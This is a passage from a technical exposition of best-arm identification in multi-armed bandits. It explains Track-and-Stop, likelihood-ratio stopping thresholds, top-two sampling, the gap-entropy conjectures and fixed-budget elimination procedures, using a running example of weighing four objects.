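Because the averages converge to the true masses, the shares of samples converge to the best shares. Garivier and Kaufmann proved that, as δ approaches zero, the average number of samples divided by log(1/δ) approaches the characteristic time T*, which matches the lower bound. They knew of no earlier procedure with this property. Their proof gives a limit of exactly T* for success-or-failure readings. For other common noise distributions, including Gaussian noise, it gives a limit of at most αT*, where α can be any chosen number above 1.

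Barrier and colleagues list four weaknesses. The guarantee does not cover any particular δ. The rate √t is arbitrary, since the proof works for any rate between a constant and a fixed fraction of t. Early averages fluctuate, which makes the targets fluctuate too. Finally, the experimenter starts favouring some objects before the data show any real difference between them.

Exploration-Biased Sampling replaces the plug-in estimate. The experimenter puts a confidence interval around each object's average and, among all the sets of masses that fit inside the intervals, uses the one whose smallest optimal share of weighings is largest. While all the intervals overlap, this set has every object equally heavy, so the experimenter weighs them in turn. As the intervals shrink, the shares move towards the optimal ones. Every object still receives on the order of √t readings, but this rate follows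 from the width of the intervals and does not have to be imposed.

### The likelihood-ratio stopping test

The stopping rule in Track-and-Stop goes back to Chernoff. For two objects, the experimenter finds the masses that make the readings most probable if object 1 is at least as heavy as object 2, and then the masses that make them most probable if it is not. The statistic is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. When object 1 has the higher average, the best fit with object 1 heavier uses the two averages as they are. The best fit the other way round gives both objects the same mass, the average of all their readings together. For Gaussian noise, with n₁ and n₂ readings and averages x₁ and x₂, the statistic comes to

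Z = [n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)] × (x₁ − x₂)² / (2σ²).

The test statistic for two objects is the evidence against the closest alternative from the lower bound, calculated with average readings in place of true masses. The experimenter compares the leader with every other object and stops when the smallest of these statistics exceeds the threshold. Garivier and Kaufmann also explain the test as data compression: the experimenter stops when, for every rival, describing the leader's readings and the rival's readings separately takes less space than describing them together, by more than the threshold.

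In practice they suggest the threshold log((1 + log t)/δ). Suppose that objects 1 and 2 in the running example have had 12 readings each and that their averages equal their masses. Then n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) is 6, the squared difference over 2σ² is 0.5, and the statistic is 3.0. The threshold after 24 weighings is about 4.4, so the experimenter continues. Each further pair of readings adds 0.25 to the statistic. It reaches 4.5 after eighteen readings each, just below the threshold, which has risen slightly, and passes it at 4.75 after nineteen. Two readings of object 3 and one of object 4 are enough to rule those out, so the experimenter stops after about 41 weighings, compared with the lower bound of 22.

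At the lower bound, the top two objects have 10.6 readings each and the statistic is 2.65, which equals the confidence term kl(δ, 1 − δ). The samples are divided nearly the same way in both cases, so the difference between 22 and 41 comes almost entirely from the threshold.

The test also needs fewer readings than a comparison of two separate intervals. With intervals, the gap must exceed the sum of the two margins, which allows for both averages being off by their full margins in opposite directions. Independent errors rarely combine this way, and the likelihood ratio takes this into account. When both objects are measured equally often and the threshold is the same, intervals need twice as many readings.

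### Why safe thresholds are conservative

The practical threshold has not been proven to keep the chance of a wrong answer at or below δ, and the thresholds that have been are higher. If the masses were known, the chance that a likelihood ratio in favour of a false claim ever exceeds 1/δ would be at most δ, however often the experimenter checked. But the test uses the masses that best fit the readings, so when the lighter of two objects looks heavier, the test exaggerates the evidence that it is. For success-or-failure readings, Garivier and Kaufmann bound the exaggeration by a factor of 2t after t samples. Raising the threshold from log(1/δ) to log(2t/δ) cancels that factor, and replacing δ by δ/(K − 1) covers the K − 1 objects that could wrongly beat the best one. The resulting threshold is log(2t(K − 1)/δ).

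Jourdan and Degenne proved a threshold for Gaussian readings that grows with log log t instead of log t, but its larger constants make it the higher of the two in short experiments. The table gives each threshold at the point where the experimenter would stop in the running example, with δ = 5% and averages equal to the true masses. The threshold for success-or-failure readings is included only to show its size, since its proof does not cover Gaussian noise.

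| Threshold | Evidence required | Readings of each of the top two | Total weighings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence term in the lower bound | 2.65 | 10.6 | 22 |
| Practical threshold, no proof | 4.5 | 19 | 41 |
| Proved for success-or-failure readings | 9.2 | 37 | 80 |
| Proved for Gaussian readings | about 14 | about 56 | about 120 |

A proved threshold has to hold for every instance, every sampling rule and every moment at which the experimenter might stop. If two objects differed by only 0.001, the experimenter would check the statistic hundreds of thousands of times, and any of those checks could mislead. The same threshold applies to easy instances, where the risk is much smaller. In the running example, object 2 is 0.2 lighter than object 1, and the experimenter would stop on the wrong answer after one reading of each only if object 2 read at least 0.79 more than object 1. That happens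 about once in 4,000 experiments, and later checks are even less likely to mislead. With the practical threshold, the total chance of a wrong answer is below 0.1%, although the experimenter was willing to accept 5%.

In simulations, Garivier and Kaufmann also found even the practical threshold too cautious, and Jourdan and Degenne, who used it at δ = 10%, observed error rates several orders of magnitude lower. An experimenter who needs a strict guarantee therefore takes enough samples to reach a much lower error rate than requested.

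Because of this caution, the test's error guarantee holds for any sampling rule the experimenter uses to choose what to weigh. A poor rule makes the experiment longer but does not make the answer less reliable.

### The original simulations

Garivier and Kaufmann compared five procedures on success-or-failure readings with δ = 10%, averaging over 3,000 runs. The first scenario had four arms with success rates of 50%, 45%, 43% and 40%, and the second had five with rates of 30%, 21%, 20%, 19% and 18%. Two procedures were versions of Track-and-Stop. KL-LUCB and KL-Racing use the Kullback-Leibler intervals described above. Racing is a form of successive elimination that drops at most one arm per round. Chernoff-Racing samples like KL-Racing but eliminates arms with the likelihood-ratio test. The first row below is calculated from the lower bound and the best shares that Garivier and Kaufmann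 report.

| Procedure | Average samples, scenario 1 | Average samples, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | about 1,740 | about 575 |
| Track-and-Stop, best-challenger version | 3,968 | 1,370 |
| Track-and-Stop, as described above | 4,052 | 1,406 |
| Chernoff-Racing | 4,516 | 3,078 |
| KL-LUCB | 8,437 | 2,716 |
| KL-Racing | 9,590 | 3,334 |

In scenario 1, changing only the elimination test cuts the samples that racing needs by more than half, about as much as expected from comparing intervals with likelihood ratios. Track-and-Stop saves only another 10%, because the best division of samples gives the top two arms similar shares, 41.7% and 39.0%, and racing already samples the last two remaining arms equally.

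In scenario 2, Track-and-Stop needs about half as many samples as KL-LUCB and less than half as many as either racing method. Garivier and Kaufmann say racing does poorly because it cannot match the best shares of samples for the top two arms, 33.6% and 25.1%. This explains only part of the difference, since dividing the samples equally among all five arms would raise the lower bound by only 43%. The new test helped racing much less in this scenario, improving it by about 8%.

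Track-and-Stop used 2.3 to 2.4 times as many samples as the lower bound in both scenarios. With an error level as high as 10%, the time taken to learn the sampling shares and the height of the stopping threshold both strongly affect the number of samples.

### Top-two sampling

The best-challenger version of Track-and-Stop, which came out slightly ahead in both scenarios, compares the leader only with the object that has the smallest likelihood-ratio statistic against it. The experimenter weighs one of the two, depending on which is behind its estimated share. Top-two sampling keeps this comparison but does without the estimated shares. In the version by Jourdan and Degenne, called TTUCB, the experimenter first weighs every object once and then repeats these steps:

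1. Apply the likelihood-ratio test, and stop if it passes.
2. Choose as leader the object with the highest average plus a bonus, which is larger for objects with few readings.
3. Choose as challenger the object with the weakest evidence that it is lighter than the leader.
4. Weigh the leader if it has received no more than half of the weighings made while it was leading. Otherwise, weigh the challenger.

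Always sampling to strengthen the weakest comparison evens out the evidence against the challengers, which is one of the two conditions for the best division of samples. The experimenter never has to solve for that division, so each step takes only a few operations per object.

*Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* introduced top-two sampling by adapting Thompson sampling, in which the experimenter draws a mass for each object from its probability distribution given the data and picks the heaviest. In the top-two version, this object is the leader, and the experimenter keeps drawing until a different object comes out heaviest and becomes the challenger. As evidence grows, a different winner becomes rare and redrawing becomes slow, so later versions choose the challenger directly from the statistics. *Top Two Algorithms Revisited* (Jourdan, Degenne and colleagues, 2022)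 extended the guarantees from Gaussian readings to any readings within known limits, and showed that the leader can be the object with the highest average reading instead of one chosen by a random draw.

That simplification is safe in the limit of small δ but takes more samples in practice. Jourdan and Degenne report that one such procedure took roughly ten times as many samples as its competitors at δ = 1%. Choosing the leader by average alone risks the early mistake that makes forced exploration necessary in Track-and-Stop. The bonus in TTUCB protects against this mistake by favouring objects with few readings.

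The main weakness is that the leader's share is fixed at one half. In the limit, this can require up to twice as many samples as the best share would. The increase is usually much smaller. In the running example it is 0.3%, because the best share for object 1 is 47%, close to one half. With nine equally heavy challengers the increase is 25%, and with 99 it is 67%.

A rule called information-directed selection removes this loss. If the leader has had N₁ readings and the chosen challenger Nₐ, the experimenter weighs the leader with probability Nₐ/(N₁ + Nₐ). For every reading that challenger a receives, the leader then receives about Nₐ/N₁ readings. Adding these up over all the challengers gives N₁ = N₂²/N₁ + … + N_K²/N₁, and dividing by N₁ gives

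(N₂/N₁)² + … + (N_K/N₁)² = 1,

which is the other condition for the best division with Gaussian noise. The experimenter reaches the best shares without ever computing them. In simulations by Jourdan and Degenne, the adaptive share was much faster than a fixed half on hard instances and moderately faster on random ones.

Another experiment compared TTUCB with other procedures at δ = 10%, on 5,000 random instances with ten arms. The best arm had a mean of 0.6, the others had means drawn between 0.2 and 0.5, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. TTUCB matched the older top-two methods, slightly outperformed Track-and-Stop, and clearly outperformed LUCB and equal division. All the procedures except LUCB and a variant of it used the same practical threshold, so TTUCB's slight advantage over Track-and-Stop comes from its sampling rule, which is also simpler.

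### Guarantees at realistic error levels

A guarantee for very small δ can leave out an arbitrarily large fixed number of samples. If a procedure needs A log(1/δ) + B samples, dividing by log(1/δ) and letting δ go to 0 leaves only A, even when B is a million. Several researchers have therefore looked for bounds that hold at the error levels people use.

Such bounds often apply only when δ is tiny. Jourdan and Degenne describe an earlier method, based on the game between the experimenter and an opponent, whose bound holds only when log(1/δ) is at least on the order of K times T*. In the running example, K times T* is about 34, which corresponds to a δ of about 10⁻¹⁵. The bound for Exploration-Biased Sampling is tighter, because its leading term can be made arbitrarily close to T* log(1/δ). But it holds only when log(1/δ) exceeds a quantity that grows with the inverse square of the smallest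 share, and for object 4's share of 1.5%, the inverse square alone is over 4,000.

TTUCB was the first top-two method with a bound on the number of samples for every δ and every instance with a single best arm, including instances with ties among the other arms. Making the bound explicit doubled its main term, but a separate proof shows that TTUCB needs only half that many samples as δ approaches 0. The part of the bound that does not depend on δ grows slightly faster than H log H as the instance becomes harder, whereas the same part of LUCB1's bound grows like H log H. LUCB1 therefore still has the better guarantee on very hard instances at moderate δ, although it performed worse in the simulations.

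An average can also hide rare but extremely long experiments. Balagopalan and colleagues wanted a stronger guarantee, that the chance of still sampling after T samples falls almost exponentially in T. Equal division already has this property, but it wastes samples on easy arms. They proved that an adaptive procedure can have it too, with nearly the same dependence on the gaps as the best earlier methods. Their first procedure repeats a fixed-budget elimination method with ever larger budgets until a stopping test passes. Their second, BrakeBooster, wraps almost any existing fixed-confidence procedure to give it the same property. Both results are theoretical, and they do not claim that either procedure is faster in practice.

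In *Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification*, Yao, Zhao and Zhou (2026) strengthen successive elimination by running it repeatedly with growing limits on the number of samples and keeping at least the better half of the arms after each elimination. Unlike the original, their procedure has a finite average number of samples on every instance with a single best arm. Apart from constant factors and one extra term for telling the top two arms apart, it needs no more samples than a procedure tailored to the instance. They checked the main theorems in the proof language Lean. However, the constants are large, so the procedure would not help someone comparing four objects on a scale.

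The likelihood-ratio test has also spread to problems where each sample is more than a single number. *Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) applies it to treatments that act partly through an intermediate variable, to find the treatment with the best outcome when that variable behaves as it would under a baseline treatment. The statistic again measures the evidence against the closest model in which another treatment is at least as good.

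Such extensions can make the threshold even more conservative. *Best Arm Identification with Unknown Post-Action Context Distribution* (2026) studies the setting where each sample also reveals a context after the arm is chosen. When the distribution of contexts is unknown, a threshold that starts from 2 log(1/δ) would double the number of samples even in the limit of small δ. The paper proposes a threshold that starts from log(1/δ), which removes the doubling and still guarantees the error level under any sampling rule.

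## The extra cost of not knowing the gaps

The confidence term does not include the samples needed to find out how small the gaps are. The guarantee for Track-and-Stop does not reflect them either, because the confidence term outgrows everything else as δ goes to zero. At an error level of 5% or 10%, these samples can make up a large part of the experiment.

### Two arms and an unknown gap

The simplest case has a single arm with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The experimenter must decide whether its mean is above or below a known threshold. This is a two-arm problem with one mean already known. The gap Δ is the distance from the arm's mean to the threshold. An experimenter who knows Δ needs on the order of 1/Δ² samples at a fixed error level.

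An experimenter who doesn't know Δ can test a series of guesses. Chen and Li (2015), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity for Best Arm Identification*, describe a test that runs in rounds. In round r the experimenter supposes that the gap is 1/2ʳ, takes enough samples to detect a gap of that size, and stops if the average lies more than half that distance from the threshold. Otherwise the next round tries a gap half as large. Each round could end in a mistake, so the experimenter allows round r an error probability of δ/(10r²), which keeps the total below the tolerated error δ however many rounds there are.

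The number of samples in round r is proportional to log(20r²/δ)/Δ², where Δ is the gap tried in that round. Since r is about log₂(1/Δ), the logarithm contains a term that grows like log log(1/Δ), an iterated logarithm, which increases extremely slowly. At δ = 0.05, shrinking the gap from 1/8 to about one in a million raises log(20r²/δ) from 8.2 to 12.0, while 1/Δ² rises 17 billion-fold.

Farrell proved in 1964 that, for any δ-correct test that does not know the gap Δ in advance, there are arbitrarily small gaps at which the average number of samples is at least on the order of log log(1/Δ)/Δ². The proof uses the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a running total of pure noise strays from zero. After t readings the typical distance is √t, but the total repeatedly reaches heights near √(2t log log t). An experimenter who checks after every reading must set the stopping threshold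 above these peaks.

Chen and Li found a simpler proof. Suppose that a test uses about c/Δ² samples at each of N widely spaced gaps. When the mean is above the threshold by one of these gaps, the test usually answers "above" after a number of samples that falls in a window around 1/Δ². Now suppose that the mean is really a tiny distance below the threshold. The readings look much the same, so the test still answers "above" within that window with probability at least e^(−2c)/4. The windows don't overlap, so the N probabilities add up, and every one of these answers is wrong. Their total can't exceed δ, which means that

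c ≥ ½ log(N/(4δ)).

Preparing for N scales therefore adds about ½ log N, and the number of scales between 1 and Δ grows roughly like log(1/Δ).

The extra samples are not needed at every gap. An experimenter could test only a few gaps, such as 1/2, 1/16 and 1/65,536, each in an early round with a generous error allowance. The test would be fast at those gaps and slow between them. Chen and Li proved that the fast gaps must be rare, and that no procedure can be within a constant factor of the best on every two-arm instance.

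### Paying once or paying for every arm

With many arms, the first procedures to reach an iterated logarithm paid it for each arm separately. Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced exponential-gap elimination. In each round the experimenter uses median elimination to find an arm close to the best, takes that arm's average as a threshold, drops the arms that fall below it, and repeats with twice the accuracy. Jamieson and colleagues followed in 2014 with lil'UCB, a confidence-bound method named after the law of the iterated logarithm. Both need on the order of

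(1/Δ₂²)(log(1/δ) + log log(1/Δ₂)) + … + (1/Δ_K²)(log(1/δ) + log log(1/Δ_K))

samples, where K is the number of arms and arm 1 is the best. Jamieson and colleagues believed that nobody could improve on this by more than a constant factor.

Chen and Li disproved this with a simple instance in which one arm has a mean of 0.5 + Δ and all the others have a mean of 0.5. In earlier procedures, the iterated logarithm multiplies the number of samples for every arm, although all the gaps are the same and the experimenter needs to learn their size only once. Chen and Li's procedure first tests a random selection of arms to estimate what fraction are clearly worse than a near-best arm, and samples every arm for elimination only if that fraction is large. The iterated logarithm then multiplies only one 1/Δ² term instead of K − 1 of them.

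This saving is impossible when the arms lie at many different distances from the best. Chen and Li constructed instances in which the gaps spread evenly over about log K scales, and proved that any δ-correct procedure needs an extra factor of order log log K in samples on some of them.

### Gap entropy

Chen and Li (2016), in *Open Problem*, proposed a formula for this dependence. The experimenter's opponent is now the variety of scales, so the first step is to sort the suboptimal arms into shells. One shell holds the gaps from 1/2 up to 1, the next those from 1/4 up to 1/2, and so on. Let H be the sum of 1/Δ² over all the suboptimal arms, and let pᵣ be the share of H that comes from shell r. The gap entropy is the Shannon entropy of these shares, a standard measure of how evenly a total is spread:

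Ent = p₁ log(1/p₁) + p₂ log(1/p₂) + …

It is zero when one shell holds all the arms, and log d when d shells contribute equally.

The formula comes from dividing the tolerated error. Suppose that the experimenter knows the shells and allows an error of δᵣ for eliminating the arms in shell r. This takes on the order of Hᵣ log(1/δᵣ) samples, where Hᵣ is the shell's part of H. Raising δᵣ slightly saves samples at the rate Hᵣ/δᵣ. The best division makes this rate equal in every shell, so each allowance is proportional to the shell's share: δᵣ = δpᵣ. Adding up the costs gives

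H₁ log(1/(δp₁)) + H₂ log(1/(δp₂)) + … = H × (log(1/δ) + Ent).

As an example, take unit noise, one best arm and 21 others:

| Gap | Number of arms | 1/Δ² for each arm | Shell's contribution to H | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 16 | 4 | 64 | 1/3 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 1/3 |
| 1/8 | 1 | 64 | 64 | 1/3 |

The three shells contribute equally, so the entropy is log 3, or 1.10. At δ = 0.05, log(1/δ) is 3.0. Each shell gets a third of the allowed error probability, which raises the evidence required from 3.0 to 4.1. With H = 192, the confidence term is 575 and the entropy term adds 211, an increase of 37%. These figures leave out a constant factor, so they show proportions, not numbers of samples.

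If each shell held only one arm, the shells would contribute 4, 16 and 64 to H, and the entropy would fall to 0.67. The closest arm would make up 76% of H and should get 76% of the error allowance. The term for dividing the error would be 92 if each shell got an equal third, compared with 56 under the best division.

Entropy grows slowly with the number of arms. Yao and colleagues extend the example to any number of shells by giving each shell four times as many arms as the next closer one. With 20 shells, the entropy equals log(1/δ) when δ is 5%, but this requires about 370 billion arms.

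### The two conjectures and their proofs

Chen and Li made two conjectures. The first is that the lowest average number of samples a δ-correct procedure can achieve on a given instance is H × (log(1/δ) + Ent), up to constant factors. The procedure may be designed for that instance's means, but it must remain δ-correct on every other instance. The average is taken over all orders of the arms, so a procedure gains no advantage from happening to check the right arm first. The second conjecture is that one procedure, designed without knowledge of the instance, can match this minimum on every instance up to a constant factor, plus the two-arm term log log(1/Δ)/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap.

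Chen, Li and Qiao came close to matching upper and lower bounds in *Towards Instance Optimal Bounds for Best Arm Identification* (2016). Their procedure multiplied the two-arm cost by a factor that grew with the number of arms and with 1/δ. Their lower bound covered only gaps that are powers of two and procedures that never get slower when a suboptimal arm is removed.

Two teams proved both conjectures in September 2026. Aronow, Kallus and Lopatto (2026) published first, in *A Positive Resolution of the Gap-Entropy Conjecture*. Yao and colleagues followed with a proof whose main theorems they checked in Lean. The language model GPT-6 Astra did most of the derivation and the Lean work for this second proof.

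Both lower bounds rely on windows of sample counts, as in the two-arm case. For each shell, the proof raises the mean of one arm until it ties with the best. In the tied instance, the procedure may name the original best arm with probability at most δ, because a tiny change would make that answer wrong. But the tied instances differ from shell to shell, so the probabilities can't be added together. In the example, raising the arm with gap 1/8 leaves 16 arms at 1/2 and four at 1/4, while raising one with gap 1/4 leaves 16 at 1/2, three at 1/4 and one at 1/8.

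The solution is to change a second arm. When the proof raises the arm with gap 1/8 or an arm with gap 1/4, it also gives an arm with gap 1/2 the raised arm's old gap. Both changes produce the same instance, with two tied best arms, 15 arms with gap 1/2, four with gap 1/4 and one with gap 1/8. All the windows now refer to this instance, so their probabilities must add up to at most δ. If many shells each received only a few samples per arm, relative to 1/Δ², the total would be too large. Yao and colleagues conclude that the procedure needs at least H × Ent/4 samples.

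The second conjecture is difficult because the best division of the error depends on shares that the experimenter doesn't know. In Aronow and colleagues' procedure, the experimenter guesses a total budget B and multiplies it by 100 whenever the guess proves too small. Each guess starts a new stage with all the arms and fresh samples, and each round within a stage is twice as accurate as the last. In round r, the experimenter allows the elimination step an error proportional to 4ʳ times the number of remaining arms, divided by B.

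The experimenter can see the weights during the experiment and uses them in place of the hidden shares. In the example, the experimenter should drop the arms with gaps of 1/2 and 1/4 in round 2, when the cut lies about 0.19 below the best arm. The arm with gap 1/8 should go in round 4. The weights of these rounds are 22 × 16 = 352 and 2 × 256 = 512, so the two eliminations get similar allowances.

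Every stage has the same total error allowance and the number of stages is unlimited, so adding up the allowances does not keep the error below δ. Aronow and colleagues instead show that a stage with too small a budget can return a wrong arm only after eliminating the best arm and nearly all of its close rivals, which requires many independent mistakes and is far less likely than a single mistake. Once the budget is large enough, each stage succeeds with probability at least 199/200. The next stage uses 100 times as many samples but is needed at most 1 time in 200, so the expected total number of samples stays finite.

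### What the proofs leave open

The theorems establish how the cost grows, but not how large it is. Yao and colleagues verified a constant of about 1.2 × 10¹³ for their single procedure, so in the 22-arm example the guarantee allows about 10¹⁶ samples. Garivier and Kaufmann's lower bound for the same instance is about 2,100. The entropy part of the new lower bound is 53 samples, and it does not add to the 2,100. At a 5% error, the entropy part would exceed the confidence part only if the entropy were above 21, which would take more than a billion shells.

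Both lower bounds assume Gaussian readings with equal, known noise, and means that differ by at most one standard deviation of that noise. The upper bound by Aronow and colleagues also covers non-Gaussian readings whose extreme values are no more likely than those of Gaussian readings.

The separate two-arm term remains, as it must by Farrell's result, but it rarely matters. With two arms and δ = 0.05, the form of the iterated logarithm that Yao and colleagues use exceeds log(1/δ) only when the gap is below about 1/5,700 of the noise's standard deviation. Resolving a gap that small would take hundreds of millions of samples. Adding arms usually makes the term matter less, because it depends only on the smallest gap, while H sums a contribution from every gap.

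### Judging an agent against the lower bound

An agent may take more samples than the lower bound because it samples badly or because it does not know the gaps in advance. In the simulations by Barrier and colleagues described earlier, Track-and-Stop exceeded the lower bound on the five-arm instance by about 1,800 to 2,000 samples at all three error levels, as one would expect if the excess does not depend on δ.

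That instance has a gap entropy of about 0.55 and a characteristic time of about 840. If the entropy had the same multiplier as the confidence term, it would account for about 460 samples, or a quarter of the excess. The practical stopping threshold contains its own iterated logarithm, which raises the evidence required by about 2.3 units after several thousand samples. This term alone accounts for about 1,900 samples, roughly the whole excess. Nobody has shown how many of these samples a better stopping rule could save.

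With four objects there are at most three shells, so the entropy can't exceed 1.10. In the running example it is about 0.5, because object 2 contributes 82% of H. The entropy is only a rough guide here, since the masses differ by more than the noise and fall outside the theorems. It is more practical to compare an agent with a good procedure that doesn't know the masses either. Such a procedure takes about 41 weighings in this example, so an agent that takes 45 is close to the best available methods, even though it uses twice the minimum. An agent that takes 200 wastes most of its weighings.

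An agent may also know more than the theory assumes. If every training episode had a gap of 0.2 between the two heaviest objects, the agent could learn that gap and would not have to search for it. It could then use fewer samples than the lower bound, as Bechhofer's plan does.

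## Identification with a fixed number of samples

An experimenter who can weigh the objects only 32 times needs a sampling rule and a recommendation rule but no stopping rule. Researchers judge the two rules together by their chance of naming the wrong object.

If every object receives at least a fixed fraction of the budget T, the chance of error shrinks exponentially as T grows. Degenne (2023), in *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification*, writes it as e^(−T/h), where h depends on both the procedure and the instance. A smaller h is better, because in a long experiment every h additional samples divide the chance of error by about 2.7. In the running example, h is 16 when the experimenter divides the samples equally, so reducing the chance of error tenfold takes about 37 more samples. With the ideal shares from the lower bound, h is 8.5 and the same reduction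 takes about 20.

### Dropping objects on a schedule

Without a target error level, the experimenter has no threshold for deciding that an object is light enough to drop. The standard fixed-budget procedures therefore schedule the eliminations in advance. Audibert and colleagues introduced Successive Rejects, which drops one object at a time:

1. Add up 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, and call the total L.
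2. In phase k, weigh the remaining objects until each has had (T − K) / (L × (K + 1 − k)) readings in total, rounded up.
3. Drop the object with the lowest average.
4. After K − 1 phases, name the object that remains.

With four objects and 32 samples, L is 1.58. The experimenter drops one object when each has had 5 readings, a second when the remaining three have had 6 each, and a third when the last two have had 9 each. This uses 29 of the 32 samples because the formula leaves room for rounding.

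Sequential Halving, by Karnin and colleagues, drops half of the objects at a time:

1. Divide the budget equally among log₂ K stages, rounding the number of stages up.
2. Within a stage, weigh all the remaining objects equally often.
3. At the end of the stage, drop the half with the lower averages.
4. After the last stage, name the object that remains.

With four objects and 32 samples, the experimenter samples in two stages of 16. The experimenter weighs each object 4 times, drops two, and then weighs each remaining object 8 times. If objects 3 and 4 are dropped, the top two receive 24 of the 32 samples, or 75%, compared with about 94% under the ideal shares. The schedule is the same for every set of four objects, so it cannot give the top two more samples when the others are obviously light.

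*Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (Lalitha, Kalantari and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which each stage uses only its own readings. Discarding earlier readings simplifies the proof but reduces accuracy here. The table gives the chance of a wrong answer in the running example, calculated from the Gaussian noise.

| Way of using 32 samples | Readings of objects 1 to 4 | Chance of a wrong answer |
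|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 2.3% |
| Successive Rejects | 9, 9, 6, 5 | 1.7% |
| Sequential Halving, last stage's readings only | 12, 12, 4, 4 | 2.3% |
| Sequential Halving, all readings | 12, 12, 4, 4 | 0.7% |
| Best fixed division, masses known | 15, 14, 2, 1 | 0.4% |

Sequential Halving does no better than equal division if it uses only the last stage's readings, because both then compare the top two on 8 readings each. Using the readings from every stage cuts the error by two thirds.

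When some objects' readings are noisier than others', the readings within each stage should be divided unequally. Lalitha and colleagues always weigh the object whose average is currently the least precise, which gives each object readings in proportion to its noise variance. This beat all earlier methods in most of their experiments. In the final stage, when two objects are left, it has no advantage over equal division, because both leave the same uncertainty about the difference. Robbins's rule of dividing readings in proportion to the standard deviation leaves less uncertainty than either.

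### The hardness measure and the guarantees

The guarantees for both procedures depend on a single number. Sort the objects from heaviest to lightest, so that Δⱼ is the gap of the j-th heaviest. The hardness is

H₂ = max over j ≥ 2 of j/Δⱼ².

The j heaviest objects are all within Δⱼ of the best, so each needs at least on the order of 1/Δⱼ² readings, and separating them all takes at least on the order of j/Δⱼ². H₂ is the largest value of j/Δⱼ². In the running example, the values are 2/0.04 = 50, 3/0.25 = 12 and 4/0.64 = 6.25, so H₂ is 50 and is determined by the second-heaviest object. The sum of 1/Δ² over all objects, with the best object assigned the smallest gap, is at least H₂ and at most log(2K) times H₂.

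For readings between 0 and 1, Audibert and colleagues prove that the error of Successive Rejects is at most

[K(K − 1)/2] × e^(−(T − K)/(L × H₂)).

The odd phase lengths come from the proof. In phase k, at least one of the k lightest objects is still present, so the experimenter can drop the heaviest only if its average is no higher than that of one of those k. The phases lengthen as the remaining gaps shrink, so that the exponent in the bound is at least (T − K)/(L × H₂) in every phase. For Sequential Halving, Lalitha and colleagues quote a bound of 3 log₂ K × e^(−T/(8 H₂ log₂ K)).

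With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the same arguments apply if H₂ is multiplied by 4σ², which reduces it from 50 to 8. The bound for Successive Rejects is then 66% at 32 samples, where the true error is 1.7%, and it falls below 5% at 65 samples. The bound for Sequential Halving needs about 610 samples to fall below 5%. Its leading factor grows like log K instead of K², but the factor of 8 in its exponent outweighs this advantage for any realistic number of objects. The guarantees therefore show how the error scales but are little help in choosing a procedure.

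Wang, Tzeng and Proutiere (2023), in *Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget*, report that elimination methods beat the alternatives in numerical experiments and have the best guarantees for individual instances. The paper tightens the analysis of Successive Rejects and proves an even lower error for Continuous Rejects, which can drop an object in any round if the averages are far enough apart.

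A procedure could also adapt by adding a bonus to the averages of rarely weighed objects and always weighing the one with the highest total. Audibert and colleagues found that this method's error is at most 2TK × e^(−(T − K)/(18 H₁)), where H₁ is the sum of 1/Δ² just described. This bound requires setting the bonus according to H₁, which the experimenter doesn't know. If the estimate of H₁ is too high, the bonus is too small, and an unlucky start can make the experimenter abandon the heaviest object. If it is too low, too many weighings go to light objects. Audibert and colleagues did not believe that estimating H₁ during the experiment would solve this in general.

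### The static oracle

Researchers judge these procedures against a static oracle, an imaginary experimenter who knows the masses but uses them only to choose each object's share of the samples. The oracle keeps to those shares whatever the readings show, and must then name the object with the highest average reading.

Glynn and Juneja worked out the oracle's error rate in 2004. An error happens when readings from the true instance μ look as if they came from an instance λ with a different best arm. If arm i receives a share wᵢ of the T samples, the chance of this for a given λ shrinks like e^(−T × [w₁ d(λ₁, μ₁) + … + w_K d(λ_K, μ_K)]). The most probable such λ determines the error rate, so the oracle picks the shares that maximize the smallest of these sums.

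This is the formula for the characteristic time T* with the two arguments of d exchanged. For Gaussian noise d is symmetric, so the oracle's shares are the ideal shares and its h equals T*. For other kinds of readings, the two problems can have different solutions. With success rates of 50% and 10%, for example, the oracle gives the better arm 54% of the samples, whereas the best fixed-confidence division gives it 46%.

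The oracle's shares are also ideal only for large budgets. Rounded to 32 samples, they are 15, 15, 1 and 1, and the chance of a wrong answer is 1.1%, higher than for Sequential Halving with all readings. The best division moves one sample from object 2 to object 3, because a single reading of object 3 is too unreliable.

An adaptive experimenter could try to learn the oracle's shares during the experiment, as in Track-and-Stop. Many procedures make the shares converge to the oracle's, but this does not ensure the oracle's error rate. Suppose the heaviest object starts with unusually low readings and forced exploration gives it only about √T more. The chance that all these readings are misleadingly low shrinks like e^(−c√T) for some constant c, which is far larger than e^(−T/h) when T is large. These rare experiments therefore determine the error rate, even though the shares are right in nearly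 all the others. Successive Rejects and Sequential Halving avoid the problem by giving every object a fixed fraction of the T samples before they can drop it.

### Whether one procedure can match the oracle everywhere

In the fixed-confidence setting, Track-and-Stop reaches the lower bound on every instance as δ approaches zero. Many researchers expected a similar result for a fixed budget, with an error of about e^(−T/H) on every instance, where H is the sum of 1/Δ² over the suboptimal arms. The oracle's error is also of this order.

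*Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (Carpentier and Locatelli, 2016) showed that an experimenter who doesn't know the hardness H cannot avoid a factor of log K in the error exponent in the worst case. The proof constructs K instances that differ in hardness, each made by lifting one arm from below the leader to the same distance above it. Even an experimenter who knows that the truth is one of these K must, on at least one of them, make errors at a rate of order e^(−T/(H log K)). Successive Rejects therefore has the best possible order in the worst case. A fixed-confidence experimenter avoids the log K factor by sampling for longer when the instance turns out to be hard, but a fixed-budget experimenter must divide up the samples before learning how many each comparison needs. The constant in the theorem's exponent is 400, so the theorem shows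 that the penalty grows with K but gives no useful figure for four objects.

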